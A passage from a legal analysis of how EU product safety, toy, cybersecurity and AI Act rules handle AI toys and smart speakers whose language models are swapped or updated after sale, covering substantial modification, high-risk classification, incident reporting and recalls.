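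A toy bear sold before 11 December 2027 comes under the Cyber Resilience Act only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Under the draft guidance, the manufacturer should be able to show, on request, that its updates have not substantially modified the bear. A company with many old bears in use therefore has a reason to release only security patches, even when a larger update would improve the bears.

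Owners can change a product too. Kumma's owners could choose among four AI models on a web page, and the General Product Safety Regulation exempts changes that consumers make for their own use. The better reading is that this exemption does not free the manufacturer from responsibility for the models it offered, because it foresaw that owners might choose any of the four and should have assessed the bear with each.

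### Changes foreseen in the first assessment

Under the AI Act, a provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes ahead. A change that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial conformity assessment does not count as a substantial modification. Article 43(4) has a more specific exemption for systems that continue to learn after sale. It covers changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined at the time of the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds the condition that the provider must have assessed those changes.

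The bear's memory could qualify for the exemption. The manufacturer might document that the bear will remember names, favourite stories and earlier games, and that its memories must not change which topics it discusses. The manufacturer would then test bears with long, strange and upsetting memories before the first sale. If a bear later began to discuss knives because a child had mentioned them often, that change would go beyond what the manufacturer had documented. CERRE reads the exemption as covering learning only within the limits of the risk assessment.

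The draft cybersecurity guidance applies the same idea to new features. In its example, a messaging app starts with one-to-one chats and later adds group chats. The update is not substantial because the manufacturer had already assessed the risks of group messaging and designed safeguards for it.

This gives companies an incentive to define the first assessment broadly. CERRE calls the assessment's breadth a "strategic choice", since it determines in advance who will pay for reassessment. If the bear's file names one model version, every model swap raises a legal question, but perhaps no swap does if the file covers "any general-purpose language model".

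The second file should not be taken at face value, because predicting that a manufacturer will swap models is much easier than assessing the results. No one could have tested GPT-5.1 in a toy before the model existed. A broad plan is meaningful only if it specifies the test that a future model must pass, for example no more than 5 unsuitable replies to 2,000 set prompts, and none that help a child find a weapon. The FDA's predetermined change control plans work on a similar principle. A notified body could reject a vaguer plan, but when a manufacturer assesses its own product, no outsider has to see the plan until an authority asks for the file.

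### When small changes add up

Suppose the assessed bear gives 10 unsuitable replies to 1,000 test prompts, and the manufacturer regards an increase of up to 2 as negligible. It updates the bear every month and compares each version with the one before. After twelve updates, the bear could give 34 unsuitable replies without failing any comparison. If the manufacturer had compared each version with the assessed one, the second update could have failed.

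The wording of the law favours the second method, because the Blue Guide refers to the initial risk assessment and the AI Act to the initial conformity assessment. But none of the five versions expressly states that changes accumulate. The comparison is also possible only if the manufacturer has kept a record of how the product behaved when it was assessed. The manufacturer may not be able to recreate that record later, because a supplier can retire the old model.

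An update to one system can also affect another that relies on it. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to sound an alarm afterwards. The first provider recalibrates its system under a plan it declared in advance, so the update is probably not substantial. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though its own provider hasn't changed it. The bear's content filter could likewise become less effective after a model update if the bear's manufacturer tuned it to the older model's phrasing.

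CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has together become substantial. It doesn't propose an interval or a threshold, and it warns that the check would add to companies' costs. Even a yearly comparison with the assessed version would detect the change in the example's bear, though possibly after ten months of worsening replies.

### What CERRE would have the Commission clarify

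The periodic check is one of several proposals that CERRE made in June 2026 for the AI Office's planned guidance. CERRE also wants the guidance to include lists of changes that do and do not count, and criteria for deciding when a change affects compliance, such as new functions that bring new risks or a significant change in performance or bias. Numerical thresholds could support these criteria where feasible. CERRE cites EU guidance on significant changes to medical device software as a model.

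Its most useful suggestion for toys is to sort changes by where they happen: in the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or human oversight. Under this scheme, a system prompt that unlocks new abilities and a reconfigured content filter would both need attention, and a company could no longer settle the matter by showing that the model was the same.

CERRE also wants guidance on trials. A manufacturer might switch a tenth of its bears to a new model for a week and compare the results. Under the AI Act, it is unclear whether this counts as research or as the release of a modified product. CERRE identifies a more basic difficulty with general-purpose AI systems that aren't high-risk. They have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no assessed baseline to compare an update with. A toymaker that rents such a system has to create the baseline itself, for the bear and the model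 together.

The CERRE paper argues that routine updates should normally stay outside the regime, because companies might otherwise put off improving their products. This concern is reasonable, and the Kumma bear did improve after sale, but the paper offers no data on how often companies delay improvements to avoid reassessment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the paper's series, and they would benefit from a narrow definition. The paper states that its views are the author's own.

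### When are two AI systems the same?

Whether an update creates a new product depends on what counts as the same product. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the AI Act's substantial modification rule is a workable test of whether a system stays the same over time, but that the Act has no workable test of whether two systems are the same at one moment. This claim mainly concerns "stand-alone" high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, which have no product safety law of their own. For AI inside a regulated product, Ferrario objects that the sector's rules are for comparing whole products and contain little about the AI component.

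Suppose one of the 60,000 bears gives a child dangerous advice, and an authority wants to know which others need fixing. Toy law treats them all as the same toy. But if a tenth of them run a trial model, and each has its own memory, a fault in one bear may be weak evidence about the others.

Ferrario's solution is to compare what the systems are for, which requirements they must meet (accuracy, fairness and so on), and an overall score for how well they meet them. Two systems are the same if all three match, and an updated system remains the same one if the update changes none of them.

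Ferrario's scheme makes the grounds for a decision visible, which helps in a dispute. Its single score is a weakness, because a model swap could make the bear better at refusing sexual topics and worse at refusing questions about knives without changing the score. Requiring exact equality is also too strict, because the bear may answer the same question differently on different days. Someone would have to set a tolerance, which brings back the problem of thresholds. Ferrario presents the scheme as a conceptual aid for auditors and has not tested it as a compliance procedure.

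Ferrario recommends that companies state a product's intended purpose precisely enough to test. Doing so would help under any of the five tests. For example, an update can be checked against "tells stories, talks about animals and daily routines, and refers questions about medicines to an adult", but not against "a friendly companion for children".

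## What does EU toy law require of a toy that talks?

A manufacturer that sells a talking bear in the EU in December 2026 must follow the Toy Safety Directive of 2009. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Toy Safety Regulation, will replace that directive, but its rules for toys apply only from 1 August 2030. Neither law has a specific rule on what a toy may tell a child, so only the general duty to keep toys safe covers the bear's conversation. The AI Act has detailed safety requirements, but they apply only if the bear counts as high-risk AI, which is unsettled.

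### The directive until 2030, the regulation afterwards

Both laws combine a general safety requirement with specific requirements on, for example, flammability and chemicals, and under both a notified body examines some toys before sale. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) finds no material change in the definition of a toy. The firm's list of the regulation's main changes includes harmful chemicals, batteries, online marketplaces, complaint channels and the digital product passport, but not AI or software updates.

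Shops can keep selling toys first supplied before 1 August 2030, but the regulation's enforcement chapter will cover these toys too. From that date, an authority can use the new powers against a toy bear sold in 2027, even though its manufacturer never had to create a passport for it.

### Can a sentence make a toy unsafe?

Under the general safety requirement in Article 5(2), a toy must not present a risk to health or safety, judged by what children of the stated age can cope with. If a talking bear sold for three-year-olds gives bad advice, it is no defence that a ten-year-old would have recognised the advice as bad.

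The European Union defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm", and a risk as the combination of how likely the hazard is to occur and how severe the harm would be. Neither definition limits harm to physical injury or requires the hazard to be an object, so a sentence that tells a child where to find knives can be a hazard, much as a toy's loose eye can.

The argument against this reading starts from recital 14 in the preamble. The legislators explain there that connected toys must comply with separate laws on radio equipment, cybersecurity and AI, so the toy regulation should not set particular safety requirements for hazards that come from AI. A manufacturer could conclude that toy law does not cover the bear's conversation.

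But recital 14 rules out only *particular* requirements, meaning the detailed ones in Annex II. According to recital 13, the regulation also keeps a general requirement because toys may turn out to have hazards that no particular requirement covers. Dangerous advice from a talking bear is such a hazard, so the better reading is that the general requirement still applies to the bear. No court can have settled the point, since the regulation's rules for toys don't apply yet.

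EU toy law comes close to covering software when it requires a toy with an electronic control system to operate safely even if the system malfunctions or fails, including from a cause outside the toy. This would matter if a lost connection left a motor running. However, the rule is one of the electrical requirements, and an electrical test wouldn't detect a fluent but harmful answer from a language model.

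### Staying safe after the sale

Article 5(3) requires toys to stay compliant throughout their foreseeable period of use but doesn't say how long that is. A plush bear can last ten years in a family, while the company may close its server after three. The regulation requires the technical file to be kept for ten years, but that period is not an estimate of a toy's life.

Suppose the manufacturer swaps the bear's model and the new one gives dangerous advice. If the general requirement covers speech, the toy no longer complies, whether or not the swap was large enough to make the bear a new product. The manufacturer must then put this right, and restoring the old model might be the fastest way. But this duty begins only when the manufacturer believes, or has reason to believe, that the toy doesn't comply. Article 5(3) does not require the manufacturer to test a new model before switching to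 it.

From 2030, toys will also have their own binding test of substantial modification. Under Article 12, a physical or digital change is substantial if the manufacturer had not foreseen or planned it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. As with the Blue Guide, whoever makes the change takes on a manufacturer's duties only if they also make the toy available on the market, so it is still unclear whether those duties apply to changes made to bears already in homes.

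For toys still in production, Article 7(4) requires manufacturers to have procedures that keep the series compliant and to take adequate account of changes in a toy's "design or characteristics". How a toy talks is surely one of its characteristics. The regulation's comparison table matches this duty to Article 4(4) of the 2009 directive, so it isn't new.

### The safety assessment and mental health

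Article 25 lists chemical, physical, mechanical, electrical, flammability, hygiene and radioactivity hazards for the manufacturer to address in its safety assessment. If the toy also falls under the AI Act, the manufacturer must take account of the particular vulnerabilities of children using it as intended.

That article does not mention mental health, which appears only in recital 16. According to the recital, the assessment should take into account the health risks of digitally connected toys, where appropriate, including any risk to mental health. The European Parliament's *Safety of toys and repealing Directive 2009/48/EC* (2025) includes this point in its summary of the safety assessment, so the mention was deliberate. Still, a recital can only guide how people read an article and cannot create a duty by itself. But Article 25's list opens with "in particular", which leaves room for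 other hazards, so a manufacturer that never considered whether a child might become dependent on the bear would be taking a legal risk.

It is harder to say what a good assessment of that risk would contain. The regulation limits lead in milligrams per kilogram, but it has no measure for a toy that protests when a child says goodbye, as the robot Miko 3 did in 2025. The legislators want the Commission to publish practical guidelines on safety assessments for smaller companies, and these could suggest a method.

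The manufacturer must update the assessment "whenever additional relevant information is available". A consumer group's published test of the bear would count, and so would the manufacturer's own test of a new model. It is more sensible to read the rule as also covering the decision to swap the model. On a narrower reading, a manufacturer could avoid an update by not testing the new model, because it would then have no new information.

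### Does a notified body have to examine the bear?

A manufacturer can assess its own toy only if harmonised standards cover everything relevant. The regulation gives two descriptions of what those standards must cover, and the difference could determine whether a talking bear qualifies for self-assessment.

Article 26(2) refers to all the relevant safety requirements the manufacturer has identified in its safety assessment, which could include the general safety requirement. If the manufacturer lists harmful conversation as a hazard and no harmonised standard covers it, the bear has to go to a notified body. Recital 69, however, refers to "all the particular safety requirements for the toy". No particular requirement covers conversation, so on that wording the manufacturer could assess the bear itself once it had followed the usual standards on seams, batteries and chemicals.

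The article prevails over the recital if they conflict. But under the article, whether a toy needs an outside examination depends on which hazards the manufacturer records in its own assessment. A company that carelessly leaves out the danger of bad advice can skip the examination that a more careful company would have to pay for. An authority could later find the careless company's assessment inadequate, but the toys would already be in homes.

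In an EU-type examination, a notified body can examine a complete specimen, the design documents together with specimens of critical parts, or the documents alone. If a toy bear runs on a rented model, examining a specimen means talking to whichever model the bear is using that day.

### Changes to an examined bear

The manufacturer must tell the notified body about every modification to the approved type that may affect its compliance or the conditions under which the certificate is valid. Each such modification needs additional approval, which the notified body adds to the original certificate. This duty is stricter than the test of substantial modification, because it covers changes the manufacturer foresaw and requires only that a change *may* affect compliance.

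A model swap looks like a modification of that kind, but the regulation doesn't mention software here. Article 26(4) calls for a review of the certificate in particular when the manufacturing process, raw materials or components change, and in any case every five years. It's debatable whether a model on another company's server is a component of a toy. If it isn't, and nobody reports the swaps, a manufacturer that changes models every four months would make about fifteen swaps between reviews.

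A notified body may attach conditions when it issues a certificate, so it could prevent that argument by making the certificate valid only for a specified model version, system prompt and filter setting. The manufacturer would then have to report any change to these, because it would affect the certificate's validity. This wouldn't help if the model supplier made the change without telling the manufacturer.

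None of this applies to a bear that the manufacturer assessed itself. The manufacturer must keep its file up to date, but it doesn't have to tell anyone outside the company about a new model.

### Does the digital product passport record software versions?

It does not have to. Annex VI lists what a passport must contain:

- identifiers for the toy and for the companies responsible for it, with a colour picture;
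- the laws the toy complies with and the standards the manufacturer used;
- any notified body involved, and its certificate;
- certain allergenic fragrances;
- a channel for complaints.

The digital product passport for a scented, talking bear may have to list the perfume in its stuffing, but not the language model that generates its speech. The passport covers a model of toy rather than an individual toy, so it couldn't show that one bear had missed a software update.

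The passport must be "accurate, complete and up to date", but this applies only to the information it contains. If a new AI model doesn't change the listed laws, standards or certificate, the passport can stay as it is, and an inspector who scans the code would see the same page as before.

This would be fairly easy to fix. Manufacturers are already allowed to put further information behind the same code if they keep it separate from the compulsory part, so a company could publish a log of its model versions there. The Commission can also add items to Annex VI without a new law, to keep up with technical progress, so it could add two lines for the model version and the date of the last change. The passport must stay available for ten years, even if the manufacturer goes bankrupt, so the log could outlast the company's own website.

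### Acting against a toy that meets every specific rule

If authorities have sufficient reason to believe that a toy presents a risk, they must evaluate it against all of the regulation's requirements, including the general one. If the toy fails, they order the company to correct it within a reasonable time. The company must correct all the affected toys it has supplied anywhere in the EU. If it doesn't do enough, authorities can stop sales or have the toy withdrawn or recalled.

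Recital 80 confirms that authorities can act against a dangerous toy even if it meets every particular requirement, and nothing in the recital excludes speech. Conversations like those the PIRG researchers had with the Kumma bear would give an EU authority grounds to start an evaluation.

An authority would find it harder to prove a risk from a toy's speech than from a physical defect. A laboratory can measure the force needed to pull off a teddy bear's eye. For speech, the authority has to show how likely a harmful reply is and how much damage it could do, even though the toy may answer differently each time. The manufacturer might also replace the AI model during the investigation, leaving the authority with evidence about a version no longer in use.

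Article 48 lets the Commission impose conditions on a single toy or a whole category of toys, or withdraw or recall them. In urgent cases, its measures can take effect immediately. The Commission can use this power only if national authorities have taken different approaches to the risk and no other procedure in the regulation can deal with it. If France banned chatbot toys and Germany allowed them, that would meet the first requirement.

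### Is the bear high-risk under the AI Act?

The legislators left AI hazards to the AI Act, but most of that Act's safety requirements apply only to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), AI in a product is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if it meets two conditions. First, the AI must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or be such a product itself. Second, that product must require third-party conformity assessment.

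Toy law is one of the laws concerned. The bear's model can be high-risk even though it runs on a server, because the Commission says a remote service or a software update can be high-risk too.

The European Commission considers an AI system a product in its own right if a company places it on the market independently, it has its own intended purpose, and one of the listed laws regulates it directly. The model behind the bear doesn't meet these conditions, because families don't buy it separately and the Toy Safety Regulation excludes interactive entertainment software, such as computer games, from the definition of a toy.

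It is more natural to treat the AI in a plush bear with a rented model as one part of the toy than to treat the whole bear as the AI system. Recital 15 of the toy regulation mentions only AI used as a safety component, which suggests that the legislators also thought of AI as one part of a toy. One could argue for the other view because the family paid for a companion that talks, and without the AI it would be an ordinary plush toy. The Commission does allow for AI systems that are themselves toys, though it doesn't describe one. A robot built around its own AI would be harder to classify.

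The Commission's draft describes two ways an AI system can qualify as a safety component. It qualifies if it has a safety function, meaning that its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It also qualifies, whatever its purpose, if its failure or malfunction would endanger someone's health or safety. A toy bear may contain several AI systems, some of which qualify and some of which don't.

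| AI in the bear | Does it have a safety function? | Could its failure endanger a child? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that writes the replies | No, if its purpose is to entertain | Arguably, through dangerous advice |
| AI filter that blocks harmful replies | Yes, if its stated purpose is to protect the child | Yes, if it lets dangerous advice through |
| Speech recognition | No | Only if a misheard question leads to a dangerous answer |
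| Song recommender | No | No |

The last row is the Commission's example of a toy without a safety component, a connected toy that recommends music. This is an easy case and doesn't help much with a toy bear that will discuss anything. The draft's example of a household gas appliance is more useful. An AI that adjusts the flame to save energy has no safety function, but it's a safety component if its failure could cause carbon monoxide to form. By the same logic, a model meant to entertain would be a safety component if its failure could lead a child to go and get a knife.

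Manufacturers have two good objections. A language model that gives bad advice may be working as designed, and a child has to act on the advice before any injury happens. The draft partly answers the first objection by counting incorrect outputs as failures. On the second, the Commission requires only that a failure puts someone at risk. Its definition of harm includes psychological trauma that significantly affects a person's ability to carry out ordinary activities, though fright or embarrassment would not meet that threshold.

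The Commission also says the danger must be more than theoretical. The number of toys matters here, because if 60,000 bears each have five conversations a day, a fault that appears in one conversation in 100,000 will appear about three times a day.

The filter is the clearest candidate, provided it is an AI system and not just a list of forbidden words. A company that advertises "AI safety filters" to parents has more or less said that the filter has a safety function. Companies therefore have a reason to describe the filter more vaguely, for instance as a tool for "age-appropriate quality". If the filter alone were high-risk, the manufacturer might also claim that swapping the chat model did not change the high-risk system, even though the swap could change how well the filter works.

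Since the Commission published this draft in May, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July regulation amending the AI Act, has revised the definition of a safety component because legislators thought the old one was too broad. Under recital 7, the provider's intended purpose decides whether AI has a safety function, and AI meant solely for user assistance, convenience or better performance has none. This helps a manufacturer whose model only entertains. But the recital covers only the safety function, and the case for treating the chat model as a safety component rests on what happens when it fails.

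If the manufacturer follows harmonised standards and is legally allowed to assess the bear itself, then on a literal reading the bear is not "required" to undergo third-party assessment, and its AI isn't high-risk.

Under Recital 15 of the toy regulation, however, a manufacturer's choice to opt out of third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards should not affect whether the AI is high-risk. The legislators evidently wanted to prevent companies from choosing their own risk class through their choice of assessment. The Commission goes further and treats self-assessment that depends on harmonised standards as equivalent to third-party assessment for this purpose. Every toy under the regulation takes one of those two routes, so on the Commission's reading every toy meets the second condition. Whether the bear is high-risk would then depend entirely on whether its AI is a safety component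 or a product.

The literal reading still has some support, because recital 15 refers to toys "that require a third-party conformity assessment", which suggests that some do not. The recital also belongs to a regulation that won't apply to toys until 2030. Classification will matter from 2028, when new toys will still come under the 2009 directive, so a manufacturer might object to using a later preamble to interpret the older law.

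High-risk status would give the bear's maker duties that toy law doesn't contain, but it would not guarantee that an outsider examined the bear. The European Union confirms in recital 20 of the Omnibus that a manufacturer can still rely on harmonised standards where the product law allows it.

The case for treating an open-ended chatbot bear as high-risk is stronger than the song recommender example suggests, especially if the bear has an AI safety filter. But it isn't strong enough for a parent to rely on, because the Commission's guidelines are a draft and the Commission says their examples are not exhaustive.

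### What protects a child if the bear is not high-risk?

The general safety requirement of toy law still applies, and authorities can still enforce it. EU rules on radio equipment, cybersecurity and recalls cover other parts of the problem.

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some practices whatever the system's risk class. One ban covers AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age. It applies if the AI materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, even if the company did not intend this.

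A bear that kept a lonely child talking through the night, week after week, might meet this test. The frightened face Miko 3 makes when told goodbye probably wouldn't without evidence that it significantly harmed children. Kumma's explicit conversations also fit the test poorly, because what the bear said could harm a child without changing the child's behaviour. The ban is aimed at manipulation, and much of what testers found in AI toys seems to result more from carelessness.

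The Omnibus adds a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, including systems whose providers failed to take reasonable precautions against it. The legislators were concerned with images, video, audio and similar material, so the ban probably does not cover a toy bear that talks to a child about sex.

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cobalt notes. Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A notice on the box can inform a parent, but it does less for a four-year-old, who may be told that a toy bear is a computer and still believe that it gets lonely. Providers must also mark AI-generated audio in a form that machines can detect, which helps to identify fakes but does little to make the toy's advice safe.

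A manufacturer could meet all of these duties and still swap the model without testing the new one first.

### Monitoring and incident reports

If the bear is high-risk, Article 72 of the AI Act requires its provider to run a post-market monitoring system. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on how the AI performs throughout its lifetime, and use them to check that it still complies. The provider must also have a written monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation. This suits a toy whose behaviour changes after sale much better than the complaints register in toy law does, because the manufacturer can't just wait for parents to report problems.

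The Act doesn't say how many conversations to check, or how often. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for the monitoring plan. Under the Omnibus, it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The legislators wanted to let companies fit their monitoring to their own organisation, but a voluntary template also makes it harder to compare toymakers' monitoring.

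Data may be hard to get because a family that uses a toy privately has no monitoring duties, unlike a business that uses a high-risk system. The manufacturer would have to rely on complaints, test conversations or recordings of real children, and such recordings raise privacy problems.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them and within 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include serious harm to a person's health that the AI caused directly or indirectly, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The manufacturer would probably have to report a child's broken leg if the child had been following the bear's advice, but there may be nothing to report if the child ignored that advice, even though the fault is the same.

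Under Article 73, a provider investigating an accident must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A toymaker that wants to replace the toy's AI model should therefore tell the authority first, and it would be wise to preserve the old version, if the supplier still offers it.

### When the rules start to apply

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Recital 40 of the adopted text gives 2 December 2027 as the date when the rules for high-risk AI start to apply to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software. They apply to high-risk AI in products such as toys from 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act provided.

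| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | End of the extra time to mark AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in toys and other products |
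| 1 August 2030 | Toy Safety Regulation replaces the 2009 directive |

Recital 40 postpones only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI. Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter, so formally they have applied since August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rule that would classify a toy's AI as high-risk has been postponed, so a toymaker is unlikely to have either duty before August 2028.

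Some toys will stay outside the high-risk rules for longer. Under recital 39, a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, if the design stays unchanged. This departs from the usual principle that each unit must meet the rules in force when it is first supplied. For example, a manufacturer that sold one bear in July 2028 could sell a hundred thousand identical ones over the following years without meeting the high-risk rules.

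A significant change to the design ends the exemption, and replacing the language model could well count as one. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to keep the old model for as long as possible, even if a newer one is safer for children. If the supplier retires the old model, the manufacturer may have to either make the bear comply fully with the AI Act or take it off the market.

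## What do EU rules for other connected consumer products require after sale?

A smart speaker that runs on a language model can change after sale in the same ways as a talking bear. The two EU laws that matter most for it are the General Product Safety Regulation, which covers dangers that more specialised laws leave out, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which will require manufacturers to keep releasing security updates for years.

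Suppose a company has sold 100,000 Wi-Fi speakers at €120 each. The speakers answer household questions and control the lights. In the second year, the company replaces their language model. A user then asks how to clear a blocked drain, and the speaker's answer is to mix bleach with an acidic cleaner, which releases chlorine gas.

### Which parts of the General Product Safety Regulation apply?

*Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023) applies in full only to products without a harmonised safety law of their own. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission gives furniture and gym equipment as examples, and it also counts apps and chatbots as products. Toys have their own law, and radio equipment law covers anything with Wi-Fi, including most smart speakers and home robots, so only some chapters of the regulation apply to these products. An amendment that took effect in May 2026 added emergency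 procedures but did not change this division.

| Part of the regulation | Downloaded chatbot app | Wi-Fi speaker, home robot or toy |
|---|---|---|
| General safety requirement | Yes | Only for risks that harmonised law leaves out |
| Manufacturer's risk analysis, technical file and complaints register | Yes | No, but their own laws contain similar duties |
| Accident reports | Yes | Yes, unless their own law has a specific rule |
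| Safety Gate alerts | Yes | Yes |
| Recall notices and remedies | Yes | Yes, unless their own law has a specific rule |

The general safety requirement closes a possible gap in toy law. If a toymaker successfully argued that toy law doesn't cover what a talking toy bear says to a child, the General Product Safety Regulation would apply to that risk instead, unless the AI Act's high-risk rules already did.

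The same reasoning applies to the speaker. According to the European Commission, the regulation covers features such as self-learning in electrical devices if electrical safety law doesn't, and it covers the safety risks of low-risk AI products. The drain advice therefore has to be safe under one law or another. But the chapter that requires a written risk analysis doesn't apply to the speaker, so radio equipment law determines whether the manufacturer must document how it checked the advice. That law mainly concerns electrical safety, interference and the use of radio frequencies.

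The Cyber Resilience Act is a harmonised law, so it could have removed the manufacturer's duties for chatbot apps as well. Article 11 of the act prevents this by keeping those duties in place for risks other than cybersecurity, as long as no other harmonised law sets safety requirements for the product. Article 11 doesn't keep the duties in place for the speaker, because radio equipment law sets such requirements.

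### What counts as safe?

Under the General Product Safety Regulation, a safe product presents no risk, or only minimal risks that are acceptable for its use. The definition covers "the actual duration of use", so a speaker that becomes dangerous in its second year does not count as safe. The European Commission includes risks to mental health, and says a product's design should not cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep.

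Article 6 lists factors for judging safety. Several of them suit a product with learned behaviour:

- the effect of other items on the product, including separate ones that determine or change how it works;
- the people who use it, especially children, older people and people with disabilities;
- an appearance that attracts children to a product meant for adults;
- cybersecurity, if outside interference could make the product unsafe;
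- the product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities".

A language model on a server fits the first of these well, because it determines what the speaker says without being inside it. The point about appearance matters for home robots. If a robot for adults has large eyes and a cartoon voice, its manufacturer should expect children to talk to it and assess its answers with them in mind.

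Article 6 doesn't mention software updates by name, but under recital 25, an update that substantially modifies a product should lead to a new risk assessment if it affects safety. The Commission's example is an update that overworks a device's processor and makes it overheat. A laboratory can measure overheating, but Article 6 provides no method for testing what a product has learned and no limit on how far it may learn, so the manufacturer has to work out both.

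Under Article 6, a product isn't dangerous merely because a safer alternative exists or a higher level of safety is feasible. A manufacturer therefore doesn't have to retire an old language model just because a safer one has been released; there has to be something wrong with the old model's answers.

Where a written risk analysis is required, the manufacturer must have it before the first sale. The analysis is part of a technical file that the manufacturer must keep up to date and hold for ten years. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects a separate file for units with different features that may affect safety, such as different functions. A company that gives half the users of its chatbot app a different model might therefore need two files. But the guidelines refer to units *produced* with different features, so the company could argue that a trial on its server after sale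 doesn't count.

### From a complaint to a Safety Gate alert

A manufacturer with duties under Article 9 must handle complaints in much the same way as a toymaker. It may keep personal data in its complaints register only if it needs the data to investigate, and for at most five years. As with toys, a complaint such as "It told me to mix bleach with something" is hard to investigate without the conversation and a record of the model, and Article 9 does not require the manufacturer to keep either.

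If the manufacturer has reason to believe that a product is dangerous, it must immediately correct the problem, inform consumers, and notify the authorities through the Safety Business Gateway, a web portal for companies.

Manufacturers must report accidents through the same portal, and this duty applies to speakers and toys. It covers deaths and serious effects on health, even temporary ones. If the person with the blocked drain breathes in the gas and ends up in hospital, the manufacturer must report it "without undue delay" once it knows. If that person ignores the advice, the manufacturer has nothing to report, as with incident reports under the AI Act.

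The report must include the product's type and identification number, and the circumstances if the manufacturer knows them. A speaker's serial number identifies the hardware, so if the company has used three language models since the sale, an authority can't tell from the number which one gave the advice. A careful manufacturer would include the model version and the time of the conversation when describing the circumstances.

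Safety Gate is the EU's alert system for dangerous products. National authorities use it to tell each other about corrective measures, and the public can read an extract of each alert online. If a product presents a serious risk, the authority must send its notification within four working days after the measure. The Commission then has four working days to check the notification before passing it on. A company may submit its own estimate of the risk, but the authority can reach a different one.

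A delay of up to eight working days is reasonable for a faulty heater, which stays faulty until someone removes it. The speaker company could replace its model within hours, so the alert might describe a fault that speaker no longer has. The alert would still be worth sending, because other companies may rent the same model. But an authority can only report a measure it knows about, and an inspector in a shop couldn't see that a company had quietly rewritten its system prompt.

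### Does a remote fix count as a repair?

After a recall, the responsible company must normally let owners choose between at least two of three remedies: repair, replacement, or a refund of at least the price they paid. The remedy must be free, timely and effective. If the company doesn't complete a repair or replacement within a reasonable time and without significant inconvenience, the owner is entitled to a refund. The European Commission says owners face no time limit and don't have to prove that the product is dangerous.

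A software update can count as a repair. Article 37 allows owners to repair a product themselves if this is easy and safe, and it lists software updates among the things the company must then provide. A change on the company's server requires even less effort from the owner, so there is little reason to treat it differently. The remedy must also be effective, which is harder to achieve. The speaker company would need to show that the new model avoids the dangerous advice however people phrase the question, since correcting one answer is little evidence that it does.

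However, a company that can fix its product remotely may never have to offer these remedies. Article 37 gives owners a choice of remedy only in a recall, which the European Union defines as a measure "aimed at achieving the return of a product" from consumers. Replacing a model on a server is a corrective measure but not a recall, because it isn't meant to bring the product back. An owner who no longer trusts the speaker would have to seek a refund under sales law.

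Even in a recall, the company may offer a single remedy if the others would be impossible or disproportionately expensive. Refunding all 100,000 speakers would cost €12 million. If an update that replaces the model would cost €200,000, the company would have a good argument for offering only the update. This is sensible when a test can show that the fault is gone, but it is harder on owners when the fault lies in learned behaviour and the company can show only that it did not appear in its tests.

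Whether a company issues a recall or a quiet fix also affects what owners learn. A written recall notice must have the headline "Product safety recall" and tell people to stop using the product immediately. It must avoid words that play down the risk, such as "voluntary" and "precautionary". Update notes with phrases like "improved answers" don't have to follow those rules. For both recalls and safety warnings, the company must also directly contact the affected owners it can identify, which should be easier for a speaker with user accounts than for a kettle.

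### What if the owner refuses the fix?

The General Product Safety Regulation places its recall duties on companies and contains no recall rule for an owner who refuses a fix. In practice, if the company replaces the model on its server, an owner can refuse the change only by disconnecting the speaker, but the owner may be able to decline a firmware update. Recital 56 of the Cyber Resilience Act states that users should be able to turn off automatic updates.

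An owner who refuses a repair during a recall can take another remedy if the company offers one. If the update is the only remedy, an owner who refuses it can keep a dangerous speaker and expose everyone else in the home to it. If 3% of owners had turned updates off, 3,000 of the 100,000 speakers would still have the fault. The European Commission expects companies to monitor whether their corrective measures work and to adapt them, so publishing the update is not enough.

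The company could instead stop the old version from connecting to its server. The rules on recalls and updates don't clearly permit or forbid this. If the danger is serious, blocking is easy to defend as a corrective measure, but the company should then offer a refund, because it has taken away most of what the owner bought. For a minor fault, a warning would be more proportionate. Liability law determines who pays if someone is hurt in the meantime.

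### Five years of security updates

From 11 December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of connected products to deal with vulnerabilities (weaknesses an attacker could exploit) throughout a support period. Under Article 13, this period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product and last at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. If people typically keep a speaker for eight years, five years of support would be too little. Manufacturers must show buyers the month and year when support ends.

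Security updates for consumer products must be free. Each update must stay available for at least ten years after release, or until the support period ends if that is later. Before closing down, a manufacturer must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users.

Article 13 requires the manufacturer to support the product's security, but not to keep the language model running. A manufacturer could shut down the service in the third year, leaving the speaker unable to answer, and still send it security updates.

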